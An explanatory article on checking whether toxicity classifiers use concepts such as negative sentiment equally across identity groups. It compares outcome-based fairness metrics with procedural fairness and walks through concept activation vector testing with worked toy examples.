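# Testing whether a text classifier uses a human-defined concept fairly

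## Text classifiers, concepts and the question of fair use

A text classifier is a program that assigns one or more labels to a piece of text. Email filters sort messages into spam and non-spam, and toxicity classifiers score comments for rudeness, insults, threats and similar faults. Most modern classifiers are neural networks that learn the task from labelled examples, so nobody writes down the rules they follow. To build a toxicity classifier, a developer trains a network on a large set of comments that annotators have labelled. The network's labels then mostly match the annotators' labels, but they come without an explanation.

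The network may have learned that toxic comments tend to have a negative tone. It may also have learned to treat a negative tone as a weak sign of toxicity in a comment about commuters and as a strong one in a comment about Muslims. Concept-based testing is a way to check for both. Researchers developed it for image classifiers in 2018 and began adapting it to text in 2022.

### Where classifiers are used and whom they misjudge

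Platforms now leave much of their moderation to software. In the six months to September 2026, they reported about 3.8 billion moderation decisions to the *DSA Transparency Database*, the European Commission's public register under the EU's Digital Services Act, and 43% were fully automatic. The total covers every kind of content, including listings for unsafe products, so toxicity classifiers account for some unknown part of it. In July 2026 the US digital-rights group EFF, a long-standing critic of automated moderation, described the practice as a permanent feature of online speech, but granted that it can spare human reviewers some of the worst material.

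For most of the past decade, the best-known toxicity classifier was Perspective API, a free online service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores short texts between 0 and 1. News sites used it in their comment sections, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. It closes on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service and found that language model developers had used it both to filter training text and to grade finished models. The most used open alternative, Detoxify, was trained on data that Jigsaw released. Other tools guard AI systems directly. *ExpGuard* (2026) lists several, including Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, which screens both what users type and what the AI produces.

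Some platforms are also turning to large language models, which developers can instruct in words without training them for the task. Meta began testing such moderation tools early in 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Under the plan in Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), a new system replaces the existing one only after consistently outperforming it in all of the company's tests. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees complained to the *Guardian* that the systems miss nuance and take down posts they should leave alone. Meta replied that the systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans on average. Even if that is right, an average does not show whose posts the remaining mistakes affect.

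A classifier can fail a group by flagging harmless comments by or about its members, which silences people, or by passing abuse aimed at them, which leaves them exposed. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports both failures in an audit that sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services in 2024. Google's service flagged 385 statements in a set of 400 about Jewish people, although only half of the set was toxic. All five services missed much of the hate speech that avoids slurs and group names. The paper also cites research on disabled people who censored themselves or withdrew from platforms after wrongful removals.

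The problem persisted after that audit. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) starts from the observation that toxicity classifiers often treat identity terms as signals of toxicity, and so penalise neutral and even anti-racist comments. This bias can also affect language models. If developers filter training text with such a classifier, they remove a disproportionate amount of African-American English and of text about LGBTQIA+ people. Hartmann and colleagues argue in their review of Perspective that the resulting model understands these communities less well.

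### From a comment to a decision

A classifier built on RoBERTa might receive the comment "I saw these people. They are terrible." RoBERTa is a language model from 2019 that developers still adapt for toxicity detection. It is a transformer, a kind of neural network that processes each word in the context of the words around it.

The software first splits the comment into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and puts a special classification token, CLS, in front of them. Each token becomes a list of numbers (768 in the base version of RoBERTa). Twelve layers then update these lists in sequence. Each layer adds information to a token's list from the other tokens' lists, so the list for "terrible" can reflect that the comment is about people. A token's list at a given layer is called its activation, or representation. The CLS token doesn't stand for any word in the comment, but its final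 representation summarises the whole comment because the network is trained to classify the comment from that list.

The verdict itself comes from the classifier head, the last layer or layers of the network. Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used the simplest kind, a linear head, which multiplies each of the 768 numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results, usually with a constant. The sum is the logit, the raw score for a label, and it can be any number, positive or negative. A classifier that judges each label separately then converts the logit *z* into a probability *p* with the logistic function:

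*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

In *Towards Procedural Fairness*, Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022) ran the comment about terrible people through one of the Detoxify classifiers and got a toxicity probability of 0.56, or a logit of about 0.24 (a logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5). "I saw these people." scored 0.01 on its own, a logit of about −4.6, and 0.01 again with "They are wonderful." added.

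To turn the probability into a decision, someone has to choose a threshold above which a comment counts as toxic. The comment about terrible people counts as toxic at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7, a value that some researchers used with Perspective. The platform may then delete a toxic comment, hold it back or pass it to a human reviewer.

Developers usually judge a classifier by counting its errors, which doesn't show why it made them. Dhara and Sheth trained their classifier on Civil Comments, a collection of reader comments from news websites, and tested it on 4,000 comments it had not seen. It classified 94% of them correctly. But most of the comments were harmless, and the classifier was much worse at identifying toxic ones. Of the 314 comments it flagged, 118 were not toxic, and it missed 120 of the 316 toxic comments.

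To find the cause, concept-based tests use the gradient, a tool from calculus. A comment is represented by 768 numbers. If one of them is raised by a tiny amount while the others stay fixed, the resulting change in the toxicity logit divided by the change in the number is the rate for that number. The gradient is the list of all 768 rates. Multiplying each rate by the change in its number and adding the products gives the approximate effect of changing many numbers at once. In a toy representation of two numbers with a gradient of (2, −1), raising both numbers by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01. This approximation is reliable only for small changes, because the rates may change as the numbers do. In a linear head, the rates are the weights and are the same for every comment, but in a head with an additional nonlinear layer, they generally differ between comments.

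### Concepts and learned features

None of the 768 numbers is labelled "negative sentiment", so a person who wants to ask about it has to specify it, usually by giving examples. Nejadgholi and colleagues adopt a definition that Ghorbani and colleagues proposed in 2019, in which a concept is a meaningful, human-defined abstraction that should matter for the task and that a coherent set of examples can specify. For negative sentiment, the examples could be short sentences such as "They are terrible", each with a different negative adjective. Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Interpretability for Toxicity Detection*, instead took their concepts from existing annotations. For instance, they specified the concept of threat with the comments that annotators had marked as threats.

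During training, the classifier may have formed a feature, a pattern in its representations that goes with negative tone and helps to predict the label. Nobody defined this feature, and it may not match the human-defined concept of negative sentiment. It might be narrower, such as contempt for people, or broader, covering sad news as well. Nejadgholi and colleagues use separate terms for the feature and the concept, and explicitly assume that the two are closely aligned. This assumption matters because a tester with badly chosen examples could conclude that a classifier ignores negative sentiment when it relies on a closely related feature.

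It is sensible for a toxicity classifier to learn negative sentiment, which correlates strongly with toxicity in text aimed at demographic groups. Designers of earlier systems built it in deliberately. But negative sentiment is neither sufficient nor necessary for toxicity, as two examples from Nejadgholi and colleagues show. "Muslims are grieving" has a negative sentiment but is not abusive, and "You are so smart for a woman" is an insult even though it contains a positive word. Sentiment may not help at all in detecting some kinds of toxicity, such as threats.

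Suppose now that a classifier flags "Muslims are grieving". It may be reacting to the word "Muslims" whatever the rest of the sentence says. It may treat any expression of grief as a bad sign, for every group alike. Or grief may count against a comment only when the people grieving are Muslims. The flag looks the same in all three cases, but the repair would be different. A tester therefore has two questions to answer:

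1. Does the classifier use the concept when it scores this label?
2. Does it use the concept in the same way for every group that a comment might mention?

The second is a question of procedural fairness, which concerns how a classifier reaches its decisions and not only how the decisions turn out.

### Why word-level explanations cannot answer these questions

The most common tools for explaining a classifier's output assign credit to individual words. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) removes words from a comment at random, records the classifier's score for many variants and fits a weighted sum to the results. Each word's weight is taken as its contribution to the score. SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among the members of a team. It treats the tokens as the team and the score as the payout, and credits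 each token with the average difference its presence makes across combinations of the other tokens.

These methods suit identity terms well because an identity term is a word or a short phrase. In their audit of commercial services, Hartmann and colleagues applied SHAP to texts that the services had misjudged. For OpenAI's service, "gay", "muslim" and "jews" were among the tokens that contributed most to harmless text being classified as hate speech. "Lucky" and "health" were among the five that contributed most to hateful text being classified as harmless. This second result may well reflect an effect of positive sentiment, but SHAP identified only the words, and the reader has to infer the concept that connects them. The same five also include "between" and "send", which have no obvious positive sentiment.

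Nejadgholi and colleagues point out that LIME and SHAP cannot assign importance to sentiment because it is not an input token. For "Muslims are grieving", SHAP would divide the classifier's score among "Muslims", "are" and "grieving". The same high value for "grieving" could mean either that the classifier responds to negative sentiment or that the word often appeared near reports of violence in the training data.

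A tester might try to address this by averaging the values of all negative words, separately for comments about each group. The averages would be useful, but they would still mix negativity with whatever else those words have in common. They would also miss any tone that no single word carries, such as the sarcasm in a comment about Hillary Clinton that opens with "Love it". That comment is one of the harmless ones that Dhara and Sheth's classifier wrongly flagged.

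Switching to another word-level method does not remove the difficulty. Dhara and Sheth also tried Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a neutral baseline input to the actual comment. It spread credit over more words than SHAP did, and its results were harder to interpret. For one comment that the classifier correctly judged non-toxic, with a probability of 0.997, the three words with the highest values were "away", "war" and "to". It is hard to tell from these words what idea, if any, the classifier had responded to.

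Garg and colleagues imagine a moderator who wants to know whether a word such as "stupid" was enough to get a comment flagged, and whether the decision would change if the model took into account that the comment was criticising abuse. Word-level values help answer the first question but hardly help with the second, which concerns the purpose of the whole comment. Testing for a concept like this, or for sentiment, requires examining the model's representation, where a feature can exist without belonging to any one word. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) turns a set of example texts into a direction in representation space, then uses the gradient to check whether a small step in that direction raises the logit.

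## Deciding what fair use of a concept requires

Suppose a tester finds that a classifier weighs negative sentiment more heavily in comments about Muslims than in other comments. Whether that is unfair depends on the standard of fairness, which the tester should choose before measuring anything. Most standards in machine learning concern the classifier's outcomes, such as how often it is wrong about each group, rather than how it reaches its decisions, and a classifier can meet one kind of standard and fail the other.

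### Judging by outcomes

Nejadgholi and colleagues name three common outcome criteria. For a toxicity classifier, they compare comments that mention different groups:

- **Accuracy parity:** the classifier judges the same share of comments correctly for each group.
- **Equal opportunity:** it catches the same share of the toxic comments for each group. This share is the true positive rate.
- **Equalized odds:** it has the same true positive rate for each group and also the same false positive rate, which is the share of harmless comments that it flags.

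Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, write equalized odds as

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = y)

Here Ŷ is the classifier's decision, Y is the correct label (1 for toxic, 0 for harmless), and *a* and *b* are two groups. The equation has to hold for both values of *y*. Equal opportunity requires it only for *y* = 1.

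Accuracy parity can hide large differences in the errors a classifier makes for each group. Take 100 comments about women and 100 about Muslims, with 20 toxic comments in each hundred. Suppose the classifier flags all the toxic comments about women but also flags 10 harmless ones. For Muslims, it flags nothing harmless but misses 10 toxic comments. Its accuracy is 90% for both groups, yet it wrongly flags one in eight harmless comments about women and misses half of the toxic comments about Muslims.

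Equal opportunity can also mislead because a positive decision is a benefit in lending but a flag in toxicity classification. For a toxicity classifier, equal opportunity means only that the classifier catches abuse equally well across groups. It doesn't limit how many harmless comments about a group the classifier flags, so a tester who worries about silencing also needs the false positive rate.

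A tester also cannot demand every kind of equality at once. Popoola and Sheppard cite proofs that, when groups differ in their true rate of toxicity, a classifier cannot satisfy equalized odds, statistical parity (it flags the same share of comments for each group) and calibration (a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of toxicity for each group) all together.

Error rates also depend on the threshold that a platform chooses. The AUC, or area under the curve, avoids this problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. In 2018 Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw adapted it to identity groups with the "pinned AUC". They calculated it on a set that combined comments mentioning the group with an equally large sample of comments in general. In 2019 their colleagues Borkan and others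 proposed three more specific measures:

- **Subgroup AUC** covers only comments that mention the group. A low value means that the classifier struggles to tell toxic from harmless comments about it.
- **BPSN AUC** (background positive, subgroup negative) compares toxic comments that don't mention the group with harmless ones that do. A low value means that harmless comments about the group score too high.
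- **BNSP AUC** (background negative, subgroup positive) compares harmless comments that don't mention the group with toxic ones that do. A low value means that abuse of the group scores too low.

All of these measures need labels for whether each comment is toxic and which groups it mentions. Civil Comments has about 195,000 test comments, but annotators marked identity groups in only part of the collection. Some labels are also rare. Of the more than 1.8 million training comments, Nejadgholi and colleagues found only eight that more than half of the annotators had marked as severely toxic.

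A tester needs about 250 toxic comments that mention a group to estimate a true positive rate of around 80% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. In Dhara and Sheth's test set, 8% of the comments were toxic. At that rate, the tester would have to label about 3,100 comments for each group.

Templates take less work to label, because whoever writes "Muslims are wonderful" already knows the right label, but they cover few contexts. Some texts that would be useful in a test have no right label on their own. Nejadgholi and colleagues point out that "They are terrible" is toxic if the previous sentence is about immigrants and harmless if it is about computers.

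### Whether a feature may count at all

One procedural standard is that a system should use only features that people consider fair to use. Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2016), in *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning*, applied this standard to predicting whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. They recruited 100 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked whether it was fair to use each of nine features of a defendant. The number of prior offences was considered fair to use by 95% of the workers, age by 44%, gender by 26% and race by 21%. Support for using race rose from 21% to 42% if it made the predictions more accurate, and fell from 21% to 17% if it made Black people more likely than white people to get a high risk rating.

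The researchers defined a classifier's process fairness as the share of people who accept every feature it uses. They then trained a classifier on each of the 512 possible combinations of the nine features. The most accurate one was right in 68.1% of cases, but only 12% of the workers accepted all of its features. A classifier that used only the number of prior offences was right in 63.0% of cases, and 95% of the workers accepted that feature. A classifier with no features was right in 55.6% of cases.

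Two later papers studied which people accept or reject particular features, and why. For *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues surveyed 576 people about ten kinds of information that COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool, collects about defendants. Of the 196 Mechanical Turk workers surveyed, 94% thought it fair to use a defendant's own criminal history in bail decisions, but only 26% thought it fair to use the criminal history of family and friends. Most of the workers rejected five of the ten features, although the ten did not include race or gender. A second sample of 380 people, more representative of the US population, ranked the features similarly but agreed less.

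The respondents also rated each feature on eight properties, including its relevance, its reliability, and whether a person can change it by choice. A single statistical model used these ratings to predict with 88% accuracy whether a Mechanical Turk worker would call a feature fair. This suggests that people judge fairness from these properties in much the same way. They disagreed more about the properties themselves, especially those involving cause and effect.

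Judgments about which features are fair to use also vary with political views. Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, had 200 workers judge each feature. Very conservative workers accepted more features than very liberal ones, and the liberal workers' support fell more when a feature increased disparities between groups.

These surveys concern features that a developer gives a system and can remove. A toxicity classifier receives only text and forms its own features, so deciding that it may use sentiment has little effect until someone checks what it learned. The decision must also be made separately for each label, because an identity term is irrelevant to whether a comment is obscene, but a classifier can hardly recognise an attack on an identity group without it.

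### Whether a feature counts equally for every group

A feature that everyone accepts may still count for more in one group than in another. Nejadgholi and colleagues illustrate this with the lawsuit *SFFA v. Harvard*. In their summary, Students for Fair Admissions argued that Harvard gave less weight to the academic and extracurricular achievements of Asian American applicants than to those of white applicants. Someone making this complaint can accept that a university may consider achievements and object only to their unequal weight.

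Their source is *Asian American Discrimination in Harvard Admissions* (Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom, 2022), which studies typical applicants, a pool that excludes recruited athletes, the children of alumni and a few other favoured categories. Harvard admitted 4.89% of the white applicants and 5.13% of the Asian American ones, so a simple comparison of outcomes shows no disadvantage for Asian Americans. But the Asian American applicants had stronger academic records. Although the pool had 42% more white applicants than Asian American ones, Asian Americans outnumbered white applicants by more than 45% in the top tenth by grades and test scores.

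Arcidiacono and colleagues estimate that if Harvard had treated typical Asian American applicants as white, their admission rate would have risen by about one percentage point, a 19% increase. They attribute part of the gap to the personal rating, which admissions officers gave for qualities such as likeability and kindness. Arcidiacono was an expert witness for Students for Fair Admissions, the group that sued Harvard, and his coauthor Kinsler was a consultant for it. Harvard's expert disagreed that there was discrimination.

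This estimate differs slightly from what Nejadgholi and colleagues describe. A fixed penalty for belonging to a group lowers every member's score by the same amount, whereas a lower weight on members' grades lowers the best students' scores most. Similarly, a toxicity classifier might add a fixed amount to the logit whenever a comment mentions Muslims, or it might magnify the effect of negative sentiment in those comments. Both are worrying, but only the second uses sentiment unequally.

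In 2023, the Supreme Court decided the case together with one against the University of North Carolina, and held that both universities' use of race in admissions was unlawful. *Race-Conscious Admissions and Equal Protection in Higher Education* (Anderson, 2024) sets out the grounds. The Court considered the universities' diversity goals too vague for judges to review. It also found that the programmes disadvantaged some students because of their race, wrongly assumed that a student from a racial minority brings a minority viewpoint, and had no end point. North Carolina, a public university, therefore violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Harvard is private but receives federal funds, so it violated Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bars recipients of those funds from discriminating by race.

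The Court ruled on whether the universities could use race as they did. None of its grounds was a finding that Harvard gave the same achievements unequal weight. The case can therefore illustrate unequal weight, but it is not a legal precedent for the criterion that Nejadgholi and colleagues adopt.

By that criterion, a classifier is unfair if it ignores or over-uses a feature for some groups compared with others. Because the criterion only compares groups, a classifier that treats negative sentiment as sufficient for toxicity in any context (false global sufficiency) could still pass if it did so for every group. The criterion also sets no minimum size for a difference to count.

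Some legal scholars would call this too narrow to be procedural fairness. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) reports Xiang and Raji's objection that procedural justice in law also involves examining the rules that bind a decision-maker. They want researchers to study the system around an algorithm and how people use it. On a platform, that would presumably include who sets the threshold and whether users can appeal, neither of which a concept-based test covers.

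### How outcomes and processes come apart

A toy classifier makes the difference concrete. It scores comments on two features: *I* is 1 if the comment contains an insult and 0 if not, and *N* is the strength of negative sentiment, from 0 to 2. The classifier flags a comment if the logit *z* is above 0. It uses different weights for two groups:

Commuters: *z* = 3*I* + 0.5*N* − 2.5

Muslims: *z* = 3*I* + 1.5*N* − 2.5

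| Comment | *I* | *N* | Toxic? | Logit if about commuters | Logit if about Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, neutral | 0 | 0 | No | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Harmless, negative | 0 | 1 | No | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| Insulting, otherwise neutral | 1 | 0 | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Insulting, negative | 1 | 1 | Yes | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Harmless, very negative | 0 | 2 | No | −1.5 | 0.5 |

If the test set contains only comments like those in the first four rows, the classifier gets them all right. It satisfies accuracy parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, and all three of Borkan's AUCs are 1 for both groups. Yet sentiment counts three times as much in comments about Muslims. This affects decisions only when a comment is very sad but harmless, as in the last row. The classifier flags such a comment if it is about Muslims but not if it is about commuters.

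Now suppose the weight on sentiment is 1.5 for both groups, so the process is equal. The classifier wrongly flags very negative harmless comments about either group. If such comments make up 5% of the harmless comments about commuters and 20% of those about Muslims, perhaps because many of the latter respond to news of attacks, the false positive rates are also 5% and 20%. Equalized odds fails despite the equal process. The remedy would be to lower the weight for both groups.

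Wang, Huang and colleagues studied the relationship experimentally in *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025), using models that make decisions about people from tables of features. They took their measure of procedural fairness from *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024). The measure pairs people from one group with the most similar people from the other, uses SHAP to estimate how much each feature contributed to each decision, and tests whether the contributions differ between the groups. A p-value near 1 counts as fair. However, a high p-value is limited evidence of fairness, because a test on too few pairs can miss a real difference.

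When the data were unbiased and the process was fair, outcomes were fair. Either biased data or an unfair process alone was enough to make outcomes unfair, and the process had the stronger influence. When both were present, their effects added up if they pointed in the same direction and could cancel out if they pointed in opposite directions. When Wang and colleagues trained models on biased data to equalise outcomes, the models offset the bias by favouring the disadvantaged group in their decision process.

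A developer who optimises an outcome measure therefore can't assume that the process has become fair too. For example, the developers of Detoxify, a text classifier, optimised it for a combination of overall AUC and identity-group AUCs, but Nejadgholi and colleagues found that it still used sentiment differently across groups.

A classifier can also be fair in both ways. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues examined COMPAS data and records of police stops in New York in their 2018 study with 200 workers per feature. In both datasets, classifiers that used only widely accepted features also had similar error rates for white and non-white people. The accepted features had little correlation with race in these data, and the researchers warn that the result may not hold where the correlation is stronger.

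### Swapping the identity term

Counterfactual fairness is another standard a tester might choose. Popoola and Sheppard define it as the requirement that a prediction stay the same when a person's protected attribute changes in a causally consistent way. In 2019 Sahaj Garg and colleagues adapted the idea to text (this is a different paper from the 2025 one on toxicity concepts by Garg, Singh and colleagues). In their version, a tester replaces the identity term in a comment and checks that the score changes by no more than a small tolerance ε:

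|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| ≤ ε

Here *x* is the original comment, *x*′ is the comment with the new term and *f* gives the classifier's score. Their example was a classifier that rated "Some people are gay" as toxic but "Some people are straight" as non-toxic.

The test is easy to run because it needs no toxicity labels, but it assumes that the correct label stays the same when one group is swapped for another, which is sometimes false. "You are so smart for a woman" is an insult because it draws on a stereotype, and most of the insult disappears if "man" replaces "woman". "Immigrants should go back where they came from" is a familiar attack, while the same sentence about commuters is just odd. Whether the swap matters may also depend on what the classifier is labeling. "Commuters are terrible" and "Muslims are terrible" might both count as insults, but only the sentence about Muslims attacks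 an identity group.

Garg and colleagues called these pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. They expected such pairs to be more common among toxic comments, so they also tried applying the requirement only to non-toxic comments. This avoids many of the bad comparisons, but it leaves out the comments in which a classifier might underrate abuse of a particular group.

A swap also gives limited information about the classifier's process. In the toy example with unequal weights, replacing "commuters" with "Muslims" changes none of the decisions in the first four rows, so a tester who compares only decisions finds nothing wrong. Comparing logits is more informative, because the logit for the harmless negative comment rises from −2.0 to −1.0. But this rise could come from the word "Muslims" itself or from a heavier weight on sentiment. To tell which, the tester has to swap the term in the neutral comment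 too. That comment's logit stays at −2.5, so the word adds nothing by itself and the rise must come from how the classifier uses sentiment.

### Writing down the expected sensitivities

A concept-based test measures sensitivity, which is how the logit for a label changes with a small step towards a concept. Nejadgholi and colleagues describe such tests as a way to reveal flaws when the tester already knows what the sensitivities should be. The tester should write down these expectations before running the test, because almost any result is easy to justify afterwards.

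Their expectations are a reasonable starting point. For Toxicity and Insult, negative sentiment about people should raise the logit, and neutral or positive sentiment should not. Sentiment about objects, as in "These things are terrible", should not raise it either. For Identity Attack, negative sentiment should affect the logit when the comment names a group, but not when it is about people in general, which they tested with the subject "These people". They expected an unbiased classifier to show similar patterns for every named group.

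Some exceptions are legitimate, such as treating positive sentiment as relevant to insults when the test includes phrases like "smart for a woman". The choice of term also matters because "immigrants", "migrants" and "expats" have different connotations. People disagree about which features are relevant, so it makes sense for several people to fill in the table separately and then discuss the cells where their answers differ.

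The tester also has to decide how large a gap between groups is acceptable. US hiring guidelines, which Wang and colleagues cite, set a limit for outcomes: the selection rate for any race, gender or ethnic group should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Nejadgholi and colleagues set no such figure for sensitivities. They also caution that a classifier that meets every expectation may still be unfair in ways nobody thought to list.

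In the table below, each cell under a subject contains "high", "low" or "no expectation". The named groups are examples, and a real test would need more.

| Label | Sentiment | Objects | People in general | Women | Muslims | Disabled people | Largest acceptable gap | Reason for any exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Negative | | | | | | | |
| Toxicity | Neutral | | | | | | | |
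| Toxicity | Positive | | | | | | | |
| Insult | Negative | | | | | | | |
| Insult | Neutral | | | | | | | |
| Insult | Positive | | | | | | | |
| Identity Attack | Negative | | | | | | | |
| Identity Attack | Neutral | | | | | | | |
| Identity Attack | Positive | | | | | | | |
| Threat | Negative | | | | | | | |
| Threat | Neutral | | | | | | | |
| Threat | Positive | | | | | | | |

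## How concept activation vectors test an image classifier

A tester must know which direction leads towards a concept before measuring whether a small step that way raises a logit. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018) developed a way to find this direction in image classifiers and based TCAV on it. They tested the method mainly on GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two widely used networks that sort photographs into categories such as "zebra", "apron" and "fire engine". These networks take pixels as input, and a single pixel can't show a concept such as stripes.

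### From example images to a score

Suppose a tester wants to know whether stripes matter when a network recognises zebras. The six steps below use a toy layer with only two activations, *a* and *b*, though a real layer may have many thousands.

1. **Collect images.** The tester needs a set of striped things, a set of random images and a set of zebra photographs.
2. **Record activations.** The tester picks a layer, runs the striped and random images through the network and saves the activations at that layer.
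3. **Train a linear classifier** to tell the two sets of activations apart. This is a small separate program, and the network itself does not change. In the toy case, it learns the sum 3*a* + 4*b* − 10, which is positive for striped images and negative for random ones.
4. **Take the normal to the boundary.** The sum is exactly 0 along a straight line (a hyperplane when there are more than two numbers). The direction at right angles to this line, its normal, is the one in which the sum grows fastest. The weights give it directly as (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives the concept activation vector (CAV) *v* = (0.6, 0.8).
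5. **Compute the conceptual sensitivity** of each zebra photograph *x*:

   *S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*

Here *f* is the part of the network up to the chosen layer, *h* is the part from there to the zebra logit, and ∇*h* is the gradient of *h*. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. The result is a directional derivative, the rate at which the logit changes as the activation moves along the CAV. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which this derivative is positive.

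With five zebra photographs, the calculation might look like this:

| Photograph | Gradient of the zebra logit | Sensitivity | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 | Yes |
| 2 | (1, −0.5) | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | Yes |
| 3 | (−1, 2) | −0.6 + 1.6 = 1.0 | Yes |
| 4 | (0, 0.5) | 0 + 0.4 = 0.4 | Yes |
| 5 | (0.5, −1) | 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5 | No |

Four of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) interpret a score near 1 as a mostly positive influence, one near 0 as mostly negative and one near 0.5 as neutral. The score does not reflect the size of each sensitivity. A step of 0.01 along the CAV raises the logit by about 0.02 for the first photograph and by only 0.002 for the second, but both count equally.

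The choice of layer can make the score useless. Just before a linear head, the gradient is the same for every input. Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022) point out in *Concept Gradient* that the sensitivity is then constant, so the score can only be 0 or 1.

### Checking that the vector means something

The linear classifier produces a CAV from any two sets of images, even if both are random. The CAV also depends on which random images the tester used. In the toy example, a different batch might have given a CAV of about (0.40, 0.92). The sensitivity of the second photograph would then be 0.40 − 0.46 = −0.06, and the score would drop from 0.8 to 0.6.

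Kim and colleagues train the CAV many times, typically 500, against different batches of random images, and compute a score each time. A direction that raises the logit as often as it lowers it would score 0.5. A two-sided t-test checks whether the average score is above or below 0.5 by more than chance would explain. They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold stricter when testing several hypotheses. They correct for two, so at the usual 5% level the p-value has to be below 0.025. *E-TCAV* (2026) uses fewer runs, with 30 CAVs per concept.

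The test ruled out at least one misleading result. In one layer, the concept of dots had a high score for zebras, but its CAVs failed the test. Among the CAVs that passed, stripes were consistently the most important concept for zebras. However, passing only means that the average score is reliably different from 0.5, and it may still be close to 0.5. If 500 scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, an average of 0.53 would pass easily.

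The test also does not establish that the CAV represents the concept the tester had in mind. One check is to measure how accurately the linear classifier separates images it was not trained on. According to Schnoor and colleagues, this accuracy indicates whether the layer encodes the concept, while the sensitivities indicate whether the network uses it. Kim and colleagues found that colours were easy to separate at every layer, while accuracy for people and objects rose in the later layers.

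Another check is to sort images by how closely their activations align with the CAV. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" concept, the top three were pinstripes. They took this as evidence that the CAV had captured the concept, since executives wear suits. But a high "CEO" score might also just reflect clothing. Nicolson and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, call this kind of association entanglement. They also show that CAVs for the same concept can be inconsistent across layers, which helps explain why a tester may get conflicting results.

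### Contrasting related concepts

Related concepts such as brown hair and black hair often have CAVs that point in similar directions, because images of both differ from random images in similar ways. A step towards one concept is then partly a step towards the other, so their scores are weak evidence of which matters more.

A relative CAV addresses this by replacing the random images with examples of a competing concept. For example, the linear classifier learns to tell brown hair from black hair, and its normal points from black towards brown. With more than two concepts, the tester can pool the alternatives, and Kim and colleagues suggest testing stripes with images of dots and meshes as the negative set.

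When a relative score compares only two concepts, swapping them reverses the vector and flips the sign of every sensitivity. If brown hair scores 0.9, black hair must therefore score 0.1 (unless some sensitivities are exactly 0). One of them will usually look important even if hair colour as a whole hardly matters to the network. This matters for the findings on gender and race below, which are relative scores.

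### A test with a known answer

Stripes score highly for zebras, which is reassuring but weak evidence that the method works. In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) warn against judging an explanation by whether it matches what a person would look at, because the network may have relied on something else. They call this mistake confirmation bias.

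Kim and colleagues therefore built networks for which they could check the answer another way. They captioned images of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks with different levels of noise in the captions. With no noise, every picture of a cab had the word "cab" at the bottom. At a noise level of 30%, each caption had a 30% chance of being replaced with a random word, such as "rabbit". Each network could learn to recognise the object, read the caption or do both.

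To see whether each network had learned to use the image or the caption, the researchers tested it on images without captions, where a network that relied on captions would do badly. They then computed TCAV scores for an image concept and a caption concept. The examples for the image concept came from each class, and those for the caption concept were images with all pixels outside the caption shuffled.

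The TCAV scores followed the same pattern as accuracy on images without captions. For cabs, all four networks did well without captions, and the image concept scored high. For cucumbers, some networks had relied on the captions. As the noise increased and captions became less useful, accuracy on images without captions rose, and so did the score for the image concept. This is the paper's best evidence that TCAV measures what a network uses, but it covers only two classes and four networks. A printed word is also much easier to separate from a picture than, for example, sadness is from hostility.

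The same networks were also used to test saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a classification, much as word-level explanations highlight words. Fifty workers on Mechanical Turk looked at images with their saliency maps and rated how important the picture and the caption had been to the network. The study used two kinds of map and two of the networks, those with 0% and 100% noise. Workers correctly identified the more important concept 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

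This result counts against saliency maps for this kind of question. But the workers never saw TCAV scores, so the study doesn't show whether people would interpret those correctly.

### What it found in real classifiers

GoogLeNet and Inception V3 had no labels for gender or race, but Kim and colleagues found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron" and that the class "ping-pong ball" was sensitive to race. Mucsányi and colleagues interpreted the published scores as showing that the East Asian and African concepts mattered for that class.

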